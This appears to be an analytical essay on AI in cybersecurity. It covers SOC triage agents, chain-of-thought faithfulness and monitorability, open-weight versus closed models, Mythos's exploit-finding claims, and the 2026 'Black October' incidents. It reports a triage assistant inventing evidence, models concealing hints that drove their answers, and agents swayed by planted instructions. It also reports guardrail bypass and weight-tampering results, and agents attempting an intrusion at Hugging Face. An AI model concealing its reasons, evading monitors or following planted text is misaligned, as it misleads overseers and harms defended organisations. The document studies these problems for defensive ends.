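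The analysts reused at least part of the assistant's draft in 98 tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 72, so they were evidently willing to use its evidence without accepting its conclusion. Some of the disagreement came from local knowledge. The assistant was unsure about 15 alerts involving a type of network tunnel, which the analysts closed as harmless because students often set up such tunnels. The analysts may well have been right, but the researchers didn't independently check the verdicts, so the study measures what analysts accepted rather than how accurate their decisions were.

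One analyst asked the assistant where a suspicious web domain had come from and found that the assistant had invented it, since the domain appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. In another ticket, the assistant reported a known piece of malware as if it had been on a university computer, when the alert had mentioned it only as background reading. The assistant had looked up the malware, so a screenshot of that search would have been real evidence about a file that was never on the computer. Links to evidence therefore help analysts catch invented facts, but they are less useful when the model has misunderstood what the evidence is about.

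*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026) reports similar concerns among 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. As these practitioners hand more work to language models, they worry less about false alarms and more about missing attacks by relying too much on the model. Most rejected using the models for core decisions such as incident analysis. Interviews can't show how often practitioners miss attacks this way, but the same kind of error increased in Bono's trial.

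### Do models mention what influenced them?

To find out whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers need to know what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers therefore added hints to questions and, when a model followed a hint, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to do so, mentioning some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

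Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. He examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%.

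Someone who read only the final answers would have found no sign of the hint in about two thirds of cases. If they had also read the full reasoning, this would have fallen to about one in eight. This is good evidence for showing defenders the full reasoning, but the benefit depends heavily on the model. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

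Young's method has some weaknesses. The search terms included ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which a model might use without referring to the hint. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. Young also counted every answer that matched a misleading hint as influenced by it, though some models would probably have made the same mistake without the hint.

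The results also depend on how researchers prompt the model and count acknowledgements. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, compared with 39% in Anthropic's experiment. The likely reasons include more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model. A SOC therefore can't use these percentages to estimate how often its own agent leaves out the reason for a verdict, particularly since the experiments used exam questions rather than security alerts.

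The same problem could easily arise with an alert, though. A triage agent might close an alert because of a sentence that an attacker had planted in an email, then explain its decision by noting that the user had signed in from the same city before. The explanation might be entirely true and still omit the sentence that changed the verdict.

A model's written reasoning can still be useful if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, called the ability to monitor this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Saxe, who was then at Meta. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises their argument that models have to write out their reasoning to solve sufficiently hard tasks, so people or software can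 check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. But changes in training could make the text less informative, and new designs could let models reason without words.

Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. If an agent writes that it plans to delete a log, a monitor can stop it, even if the text doesn't accurately describe how the agent arrived at the plan. This helps a SOC catch an agent exceeding its permissions. It probably helps less in catching wrong verdicts on routine alerts, because a model may not need to write out much reasoning to answer an easy question.

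OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Open weights let defenders test a model

A defender with a model's weights can test an unchanging version as often as they like, but reading billions of numbers wouldn't show them why the model closed the alert about the accountant's login. People who argue for open-weight models often treat being able to examine a model as the same as understanding it. A specialist quoted in a SecurityWeek article that discusses the EU's data protection rules says that, with machine learning in general, even someone with the full source code and data may find it very difficult to tell why a model made a particular decision.

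Researchers can use the weights to look for more direct evidence. Young describes a study by Boppana and colleagues that measured models' internal signals while they reasoned. The models often settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it. Outsiders couldn't make these measurements on a hosted model, so open weights make better explanations possible. But the work takes skills that few SOCs have, and it is still research rather than a routine check an analyst could run on an alert.

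Defenders can do many other tests without the weights. To calculate Shapley values, for example, they only need to send the classifier altered versions of an event and record the scores. They can do this with a hosted classifier if it returns a numerical score and the contract allows the tests. A product that shows only low, medium or high risk, as Microsoft's Entra does, gives them much less information.

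### What tests, replay and logs can show

Suppose a triage agent closes the alert about the accountant's login, and the SOC discovers the attack a week later. The agent's rationale was that the accountant was probably travelling. The table uses invented results to show what the SOC might learn by investigating the agent in other ways.

| Method | What the SOC might find | What it still wouldn't know |
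|---|---|---|
| Read the action log | The agent never searched the mail-forwarding rules. | Whether it would have escalated the alert if it had. |
| Replay the alert with the forwarding rule supplied | The agent escalates the alert in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 3 of 20 without the rule. | Whether it makes the same mistake on other alerts. |
| Test the agent on past incidents | It closed 7 of 10 stolen-login alerts but only 1 of 30 phishing alerts. | Why it does worse on stolen logins. |

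Replay gives the strongest evidence about what caused a single mistake because the SOC changes one thing and measures the effect. It works even if the agent's explanation is unfaithful. To find out whether a planted sentence influenced a verdict, the SOC can remove the sentence and run the alert again. It should repeat the test many times, since a language model's verdicts vary. It also needs a copy of the records as they were at the time of the original verdict, because an agent that searches live systems a week later may find different data.

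A replay can only test causes that somebody thinks of. The chain of thought can suggest what to change. If the model wrote that the accountant was travelling, the SOC can add a calendar entry showing that the accountant was at the office, and see whether the verdict changes. The reasoning doesn't have to be faithful to be useful in this way, because the replay tests it.

Action logs are better for finding steps that the agent skipped, and software can check some of the agent's claims against them. In the SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, a simple program could have compared every web domain in a report with the alert and the search results, and flagged the invented one. The program wouldn't have caught the mistake about the malware, because that sample did appear in the alert.

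Past incidents are the best way to estimate how often the agent fails on the SOC's own systems, but a small collection leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the agent catches all of 30 past attacks, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The collection also includes only attacks that somebody discovered, so an agent could do well on it and still miss the kind of attack that the SOC has always missed. Adding simulated attacks would help because the SOC would know about them even if nobody detected them.

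If an agent fails on stolen logins, a SOC can send all such alerts to a person without knowing why the agent fails. But it would need to understand the cause to repair the agent, or to predict how the agent would handle a new kind of attack.

### An experiment with a planted fault

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies examine how different signals of a tool's reliability affect analysts' decisions. Bono's trial shows that such experiments are possible with professionals. A better experiment would separate the explanation from the verdict and use an agent whose faults the researchers already know.

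The researchers could build a triage agent that ignores all records from before midnight, and so misses attacks that began the previous evening. They would randomly divide analysts into five groups. One group would work without the agent, and another would see only its verdicts. The other three would see the verdicts with either a written rationale, the full chain of thought, or the action log and links to the original records. All the analysts would judge the same alerts in the same order, including some attacks that the agent had wrongly closed because of its fault, and state how confident they were in each decision.

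To reliably detect a fall in missed attacks from 46%, the rate in Bono's informed group, to 36%, each group in the trial would need to make about 375 judgements on wrongly closed alerts. If each analyst judged five such alerts, the trial would need at least 75 analysts per group, or 375 across the five groups. This is more than twice as many as Bono recruited, but a large vendor or a government institute could afford it.

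Afterwards, the researchers would show the analysts new alerts and ask them to predict which ones the agent would get wrong and to describe the fault. A sixth group could prepare by replaying alerts and studying the agent's results on past incidents, without seeing any explanations.

If the analysts who read rationales became more confident but missed as many attacks as those who saw only verdicts, the rationales would have improved only their confidence. If they caught more of the agent's mistakes but couldn't predict new ones, the rationales would be useful for checking individual alerts but wouldn't show why the agent fails. To show that, the rationales would have to help analysts discover that the agent ignores everything before midnight, at least as well as replaying the alerts does.

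## Does openness help attackers more than defenders?

Suppose a company discovers that its triage agent ignores everything that happened before midnight. If it publishes a report of the fault, other customers can check the evening's records by hand until the vendor repairs the agent. But attackers can read the same report and break in at 11 p.m.

Published details of a failure stop being useful to attackers once every customer has the fix. A description of how a detection tool works stays useful for as long as the tool works that way. Published weights give attackers a capability that nobody can revoke and that they can use against anyone, including organisations that have never used the model. An argument about openness may therefore hold for one kind of publication but not another.

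### Why a detector is not like a cipher

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code system shouldn't depend on secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Security specialists use the name Kerckhoffs's principle for the idea that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes how this idea spread from cryptography to the rest of computer security, where people now use "security by obscurity" to criticize reliance on attackers not finding out how a system works.

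A good cipher can meet Kerckhoffs's standard because only its key, which is separate from its design, has to stay secret. Anyone may study the design. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker trying a trillion a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find it. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it and keep the same design.

Most detectors have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. If a company raises an alert whenever somebody signs in from a new device between midnight and 5 a.m., an attacker who has the accountant's password and knows the rule will sign in at 9 a.m. The company could extend the rule to the whole day, but it would then get an alert every time an employee signed in from a new laptop. Trained classifiers have a similar weakness, which researchers showed by disguising malware so that Cylance's antivirus software missed it.

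A defender can add something like a key, though. For example, a company with 500 real accounts could create ten fake ones that nobody has any reason to use, and raise an alert on any attempt to sign in to one. If an attacker can't tell the fake accounts from the real ones and tries 50 at random, the chance of hitting at least one fake is about 65%. The attacker may know that the company does this, because only the names of the fake accounts have to stay secret, and the company can easily replace them.

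*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* accepts that hiding a design can help a little, because attackers first have to work out what they are facing. It objects to relying on secrecy, which gives defenders a false sense of security and keeps away people who might have found the flaws. It also cites the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws this reveals. A sensible vendor could therefore publish its general method and error rates, keep its exact thresholds private, and plan for attackers to learn them eventually.

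### AI makes secret rules easier to read

Attackers may learn the hidden rules of defensive products sooner than vendors expect. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports that the security company TrustedSec used language models to study five commercial products that protect individual computers. The work took days, whereas it had previously taken skilled specialists weeks. These products store some of their rules on the customer's machine because they have to make some decisions there. Some vendors ship hundreds of rules that anyone can read after a single decryption step. Lists of exempt folders and programs are often readable too, and an attacker can use them to find places the product doesn't check.

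Elze calls secret detection logic "temporary friction". He doesn't name the products or publish measurements, and people still had to check the models' conclusions, so it is uncertain how much work the models saved. A detector that runs entirely on its vendor's servers also gives attackers less to copy. Still, models seem to make secret detection logic easier to uncover, and the secrecy also hinders defenders. Elze says refusing to sell to researchers slows down independent examiners without stopping attackers, who can find copies of the products elsewhere. This supports Hugging Face's case for tools that defenders can inspect, at least where attackers can already inspect them.

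Vendors can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own products, and they have the source code. According to Elze, their disadvantage is that testing a fix and getting it to every customer takes weeks or months, while an attacker can use a discovery within days. He advises defenders to rely more on protections that work even if the attacker understands them. For instance, if a company's computers run only approved programs, an attacker can't run an unapproved one just by knowing about the restriction.

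### Open-weight models are about half a year behind

Some of the models that make this analysis cheaper are open-weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which it tested two leading Chinese models and looked for earlier closed models that had done about equally well. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network AISI had used to test Mythos, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older.

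AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier that wasn't among the leaders. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

Other measurements are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because outside hosting companies can run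 open-weight models badly.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes a second test in which Mythos succeeded on 6% of tasks, GLM-5.3 on 4%, and two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on none. How long open-weight models lag behind the leading models may therefore depend on what one or two companies decide to publish.

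A policy of keeping a capability away from attackers will probably work for about half a year. That may be enough if defenders use the time. Suppose attackers get an equal model six months after a restricted model launches, and a hospital gets access to the restricted model after two months. The hospital then has four months to find and repair its worst flaws before attackers catch up. The same limit applies to Saxe's proposal to monitor hosted models instead of restricting them, because an attacker who loses an account can move to an open-weight model that is only months behind.

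Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders a small head start. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### A published repair shows attackers where to look

Defenders can lose their head start if they publish a fix before users can install it. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so attackers can read a security fix, work out what flaw it corrects and attack users who are still waiting for the update. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users is called the patch gap.

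*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. Using only information that was public when each Firefox version came out, the model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have stolen files from a user who merely visited a prepared web page. Each attack took less than 48 hours to produce and cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

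An attacker starting from nothing would have had to spend more. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, or more than $16,000 per version. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They spent about as much again on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed.

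Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. They recommend delivering repairs faster and keeping them private until they are ready to install. Being a little less open for a few days would protect users in this case. Security researchers already work this way when they report a flaw privately and publish it only after the developer has had time to fix it. Closed code doesn't remove the problem, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out the repairs in Windows updates without seeing the source code.

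### How much of "Black October" came from AI?

Five serious security incidents became public between 16 and 23 October 2026, and people in the industry began to call the month "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* lists flaws in the web language PHP, the decompression software Brotli, the home media server Plex, and GitLab, which companies use to store their source code. The fifth incident involved eight weak keys at eMudhra, a company whose certificates helped browsers check that websites were genuine.

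The link to AI is clearest for PHP, where AI helped turn old suspicions into working attacks. Researchers at the firm Calif found the two flaws first and had built working attacks by early August, using both OpenAI's models and human expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reporting by WIRED. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools. Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that people had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004.

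The evidence on GitLab is weaker. Hacktron's *php2shell* credits the discovery to a researcher with access to the most advanced closed models, but doesn't show how much of the work a model did. Without similar evidence about Brotli, Plex and eMudhra, it would be a mistake to count their flaws as AI discoveries just because they became public in the same week.

None of this points to open-weight models. Hacktron, a security firm, says it hasn't seen comparable attacks from them. It gave five models a working attack on one PHP server and asked them to adapt it to a different, isolated server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had all failed after more than 18 hours. But Hacktron reports only one result per model, on one server, and GLM-5.3's success against Firefox shows that it can carry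 out some difficult attacks.

Public evidence is also biased, because researchers in vetted programmes announce their discoveries, often naming the model they used, while criminals using an open-weight model have strong reasons to keep quiet.

The head of Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, reported tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the first 45 minutes after disclosure and millions later. Far fewer succeeded. The best-documented campaign took over 24 firewalls in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' infrastructure, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. At least one attacker didn't need the public announcement, since Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before it.

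A patch for Plex had been available for more than two months when a researcher published a description of the flaws on 16 October. Attacks began about a day later. The description probably helped the attackers, but it could only hurt people who hadn't installed the patch. For PHP, Wiz saw the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fall by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine.

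### Lambert's forecast

A few weeks before these disclosures, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, asked what would have happened if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but described this as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of major change.

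Lambert was arguing against much more alarming predictions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread.

On 30 October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, partly retreated. He largely stood by the forecast but was "nervous about it" and noted that he isn't a cyber expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software, and he gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. But he still saw a big difference between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure going down.

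The documented discoveries of October came from closed models, so they don't refute Lambert's forecast about open ones. His argument is weaker because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had used Mythos for more than four months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. If they repaired the most dangerous ones, a quiet September is little evidence of what attackers could have done with Mythos in April. If most of the repairs never reached users, the head start made less difference and Lambert's comparison is fairer. A month is also a short time for criminals to build a business around a new model.

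### Released weights cannot be recalled

AISI gives the most persuasive reason for treating open weights as riskier. The provider of a hosted model can monitor its users, ban attackers, improve its guardrails and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options, and anyone with a copy can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. By Kerckhoffs's principle, refusals are a poor protection for an open-weight model, because they have to work even when the attacker controls the whole system.

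Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's guardrails between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own guarded models. After they altered the weights, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others had similar results. AISI encountered few refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ament and colleagues encountered none in their work on Firefox, although they had described the task as a security exercise.

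Guardrails on closed models fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the guardrails of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that each worked on many kinds of request. Unlike the developers of open-weight models, xAI and Google can repair a hosted model for everyone at once.

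Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that when people can see the vulnerabilities in open models, they can also fix them. This argument works well for flaws that harm the model's own users, such as a tendency to follow instructions planted in an email, because those users want the repaired version and will install it. It doesn't work for misuse, because an attacker will keep the old version.

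Tom's Hardware points out that running an unlocked GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, and that security testers also use unlocked models. The cost may keep some criminals from running the model themselves, but they can rent it, as Ament and colleagues did. Hosting companies could monitor their customers for attacks, which would restore some of the control the developer gave up, but none of the providers in the Firefox experiment intervened.

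The harm a single release can do also depends on what other developers publish. If a second company is going to publish an equally capable model two months later, the first company's release gives attackers two extra months, which fits Lambert's description of an acceleration. But if every company reasons this way, all of them will publish, and attackers will get the capability sooner than if the companies had waited. Defenders without vetted access get the model at the same time as attackers, and it may be the best one available to them.

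### Observations that would decide between them

Neither the number of newly disclosed flaws nor the number of attempted attacks can show whether openness helps attackers more than defenders. Disclosures may rise because defenders are finding more flaws, and millions of attempted attacks may produce only a few successes. The table lists observations that would distinguish between the two views.

| What to measure | Result that would support keeping weights closed | Result that would support Lambert |
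|---|---|---|
| Successful intrusions before and after a strong open-weight release | A sharp rise that lasts | A gradual rise that continues the earlier trend |
| Models that investigators find on attackers' servers | Mostly open-weight models, doing work that weaker tools could not do | Mostly hosted models or ordinary attack tools |
| Time from a published repair to the first successful attack | Falls faster than the time users take to install repairs | Falls no faster than users' installation time |
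| Serious flaws that defenders repair with open-weight models | Few, or flaws that defenders with closed models had already found | Many, especially in organisations without vetted access |

A sharp rise in successful intrusions in the three months after a strong open-weight release could have several causes. Attackers might be using the new model, but closed models might also have improved in the same months, or the attackers might have relied on familiar weaknesses that older models could exploit too. To separate these causes, investigators would have to identify the model used in many cases. If they identified it in 100 serious intrusions and found open-weight models in 60, the true share among all serious intrusions would probably be between 50% and 70%, provided that the 100 cases were typical.

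Lambert and his critics should also say, before the next strong open-weight release, how much damage would prove them wrong. Lambert might still call a month "fine" if every large company had to spend a weekend repairing its servers, but presumably not if hospitals in several countries had to turn patients away. If both sides agreed on a threshold, they could check afterwards who had been right.

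## What the public debate lacks and what would improve it

When Lambert returned to his forecast about open models in October 2026, readers could compare it with what had happened since. They couldn't check a claim such as "AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers" this way, because it gives no date and is consistent with any number of successful attacks.

The public debate would improve if participants followed a few standards that are easy to check. A company that says its model found 1,000 flaws should also say how many of those reports people have checked and how many were wrong. Anyone who praises or criticises a model should say whether they sell it or a rival. A provider that reports how many attackers it has blocked should also estimate how many it missed and how many defenders it blocked by mistake. The people who respond to alerts and repair software should be able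 to say what they need before others decide for them.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good example to apply these standards to. Anthropic published a lot about the model but kept most of its evidence secret, and several critics soon tried to repeat its work.

### What Anthropic claimed and what it published

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, claimed that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They said it had already found thousands of flaws rated high or critical in severity. They also said that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

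The announcement described a few repaired flaws in enough detail for other programmers to check them. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another gave an attacker full control of some servers running FreeBSD, a related system. Carlini and colleagues also reported that, in several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but failed to exploit any of them because of Linux's other defences.

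Some of the figures were more informative than others. In one test, Anthropic ran Mythos once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and the model gained full control of ten targets. That is a low success rate, but two older Claude models gained full control of none. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two, but the announcement gave the number of attempts only as "several hundred". Carlini and colleagues were more careful about cost, noting that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50 but that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

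Developers had yet to repair over 99% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of most of them. For some of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the withheld document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash or, in practice, write a different document with the same hash, so when Anthropic releases the document, readers can confirm that it existed in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers. The document for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was therefore due by 20 August.

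A hash doesn't show that the hidden document is correct, and Anthropic published far fewer hashes than the thousands of flaws it claimed. That claim rested mainly on ratings by its own model, Mythos. Contractors had checked 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as Mythos in 89% of them.

### Ten thousand serious flaws

On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. That total is difficult to check because Anthropic doesn't say how many reports the partners examined, how many were false, or whether all the partners rated severity the same way. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Its staff consider Mythos's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic doesn't give the rate.

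Anthropic published much better figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent security firms did most of the checking.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated serious by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Rated serious by Mythos and checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |

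About 9% of the checked reports were wrong, and another 28% described real flaws that were less serious than Mythos had estimated. This is clearly worse than the 89% agreement on severity in April. The two samples may have differed, but anyone who relied on the April figure would have expected too many serious flaws.

Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws would prove serious. The final number will be lower if the firms began with the most convincing reports, but people can test the estimate by checking the remaining 4,450. They cannot test the partners' figure of 10,000 this way. About 6,200 of those flaws would be serious if the partners' reports were right as often as those in the open-source scan, but the partners may already have removed the mistaken reports.

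Some confirmation of Mythos's abilities has come from outside Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox that it had found with Mythos, which is good evidence that the flaws were real, because developers rarely spend time fixing flaws that don't exist. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos was better than earlier models at attacking practice networks.

### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

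If cheap public models could do the same work, Anthropic's restriction would keep little from attackers. Fort had tested this on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws by 9 April, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort works at Aisle, which sells a rival system for finding flaws. Baloo, another critic of restricted access, is an executive there.

Fort gave eight small or cheap models the part of FreeBSD that contained the flaw, along with some background, and all eight found it. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. OpenBSD compares two positions in a stream of data by subtracting one from the other. If an attacker sends a position about two billion away from the real ones, the result wraps around, like a mileage counter returning to zero. The position then seems to come both before one point and after a later one, and the program crashes. Fort's prompt told the models to consider this wrapping, but only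 one explained the whole flaw.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. In a program with 1,000 functions and one flaw, models with these error rates would flag the flawed function and about 666 sound ones. They would probably do better on ordinary code, which looks less like a known flaw, but someone would still have to filter out false alarms. Fort published this result two days after Anthropic's announcement, a good example of how the debate should work.

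Two other companies gave the models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on whole files without hints. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a method in which a model divides a file into parts and a separate agent examines each part.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
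| Fort | The flawed function, with background or hints | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models fully explained it |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 0 of 40 runs fully correct | 0 of 40 runs fully correct |
| Vidoc Security | One part of the file per agent | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in 3 of 3 runs each | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs on the whole file but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. Their different methods probably explain much of the gap in results, which supports Hugging Face's argument that the system around a model matters a lot. But Vidoc started with files it knew contained a flaw, while Mythos had to search whole projects without being told where the flaws were. Vidoc also divided the FreeBSD file into 42 parts and doesn't say how many false alarms the agents raised on the parts without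 the flaw.

None of the three companies tested whether the models could produce a working exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability concerned Anthropic most. The personal essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, by a penetration tester, cites ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos turned 16 to 18 of them into exploits that took full control, while GPT-5.5 managed one or two. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison. The essay concludes that Mythos was probably much better than other models at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but only slightly better at most other hacking tasks, for which GPT-5.5 was often better value.

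Fort stated the limits of his experiment, but some people who cited it didn't. R Street wrote that the cheap models were just as capable of finding many flaws, and The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, was much stronger than the results justified. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* also cites Aisle's work as a reason to doubt how large the advance was. According to the penetration tester's essay, Schneier apparently advises Aisle. His argument may still be right, but readers should know about the connection, just as they should know that Anthropic sells access to its models.

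### One flaw in curl

Critics also pointed to curl, the file-transfer program. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that a scan had found only one vulnerability, of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", as quoted by bubbles.town. Stenberg had signed a contract for access to Mythos, but after weeks of delay he was offered a scan run by someone else instead.

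Many people replied that curl was one of the most thoroughly checked programs in existence, as Stenberg notes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Such a program may have few flaws left to find. But Fort says that Aisle found six more after the developers had repaired what Mythos found. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanner reported a flaw that Stenberg calls one of the worst in curl for a long time. He presumes that the scanner uses Anthropic's models but doesn't say which ones. The single finding in May was therefore weak evidence both that curl had few flaws and that Anthropic's tools couldn't find more. To compare the tools properly, somebody would have to run them on the same version of curl with the same budget.

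Participants in the public debate argued about how many flaws a model could find. They would have paid more attention to who would check and repair those flaws if the debate had included software maintainers from the start. By autumn, Stenberg, who had to deal with the reports sent to curl, wrote that all of the project's key maintainers felt overloaded and that many new reports described strange combinations of options that nobody was likely to use. Other maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By 22 May, developers had repaired only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

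Schneier's article raises a related objection that doesn't depend on how good Mythos is. Anthropic alone decides which important systems get defended first, and people who rely on other systems have no say. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners, and asking hospitals and small software projects to comment on them, would at least let those people object.

### Alignment failure or poor security?

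A September 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology describes how AI-safety researchers and security practitioners disagree about the year's incidents, especially the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The safety researchers mostly see them as alignment failures, meaning that the models acted in ways their makers didn't intend. They expect more damaging incidents as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly. The security practitioners mostly blame the companies for neglecting basic precautions.

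Safety researchers and security practitioners are partly asking different questions. The researchers want to know why OpenAI's agents tried to break into Hugging Face, while the practitioners want to know why the agents were able to. A company may have both badly behaved agents and a badly secured test environment. These problems suggest different repairs, retraining the model for the first and fixing the network for the second, and neither repair would solve the other problem.

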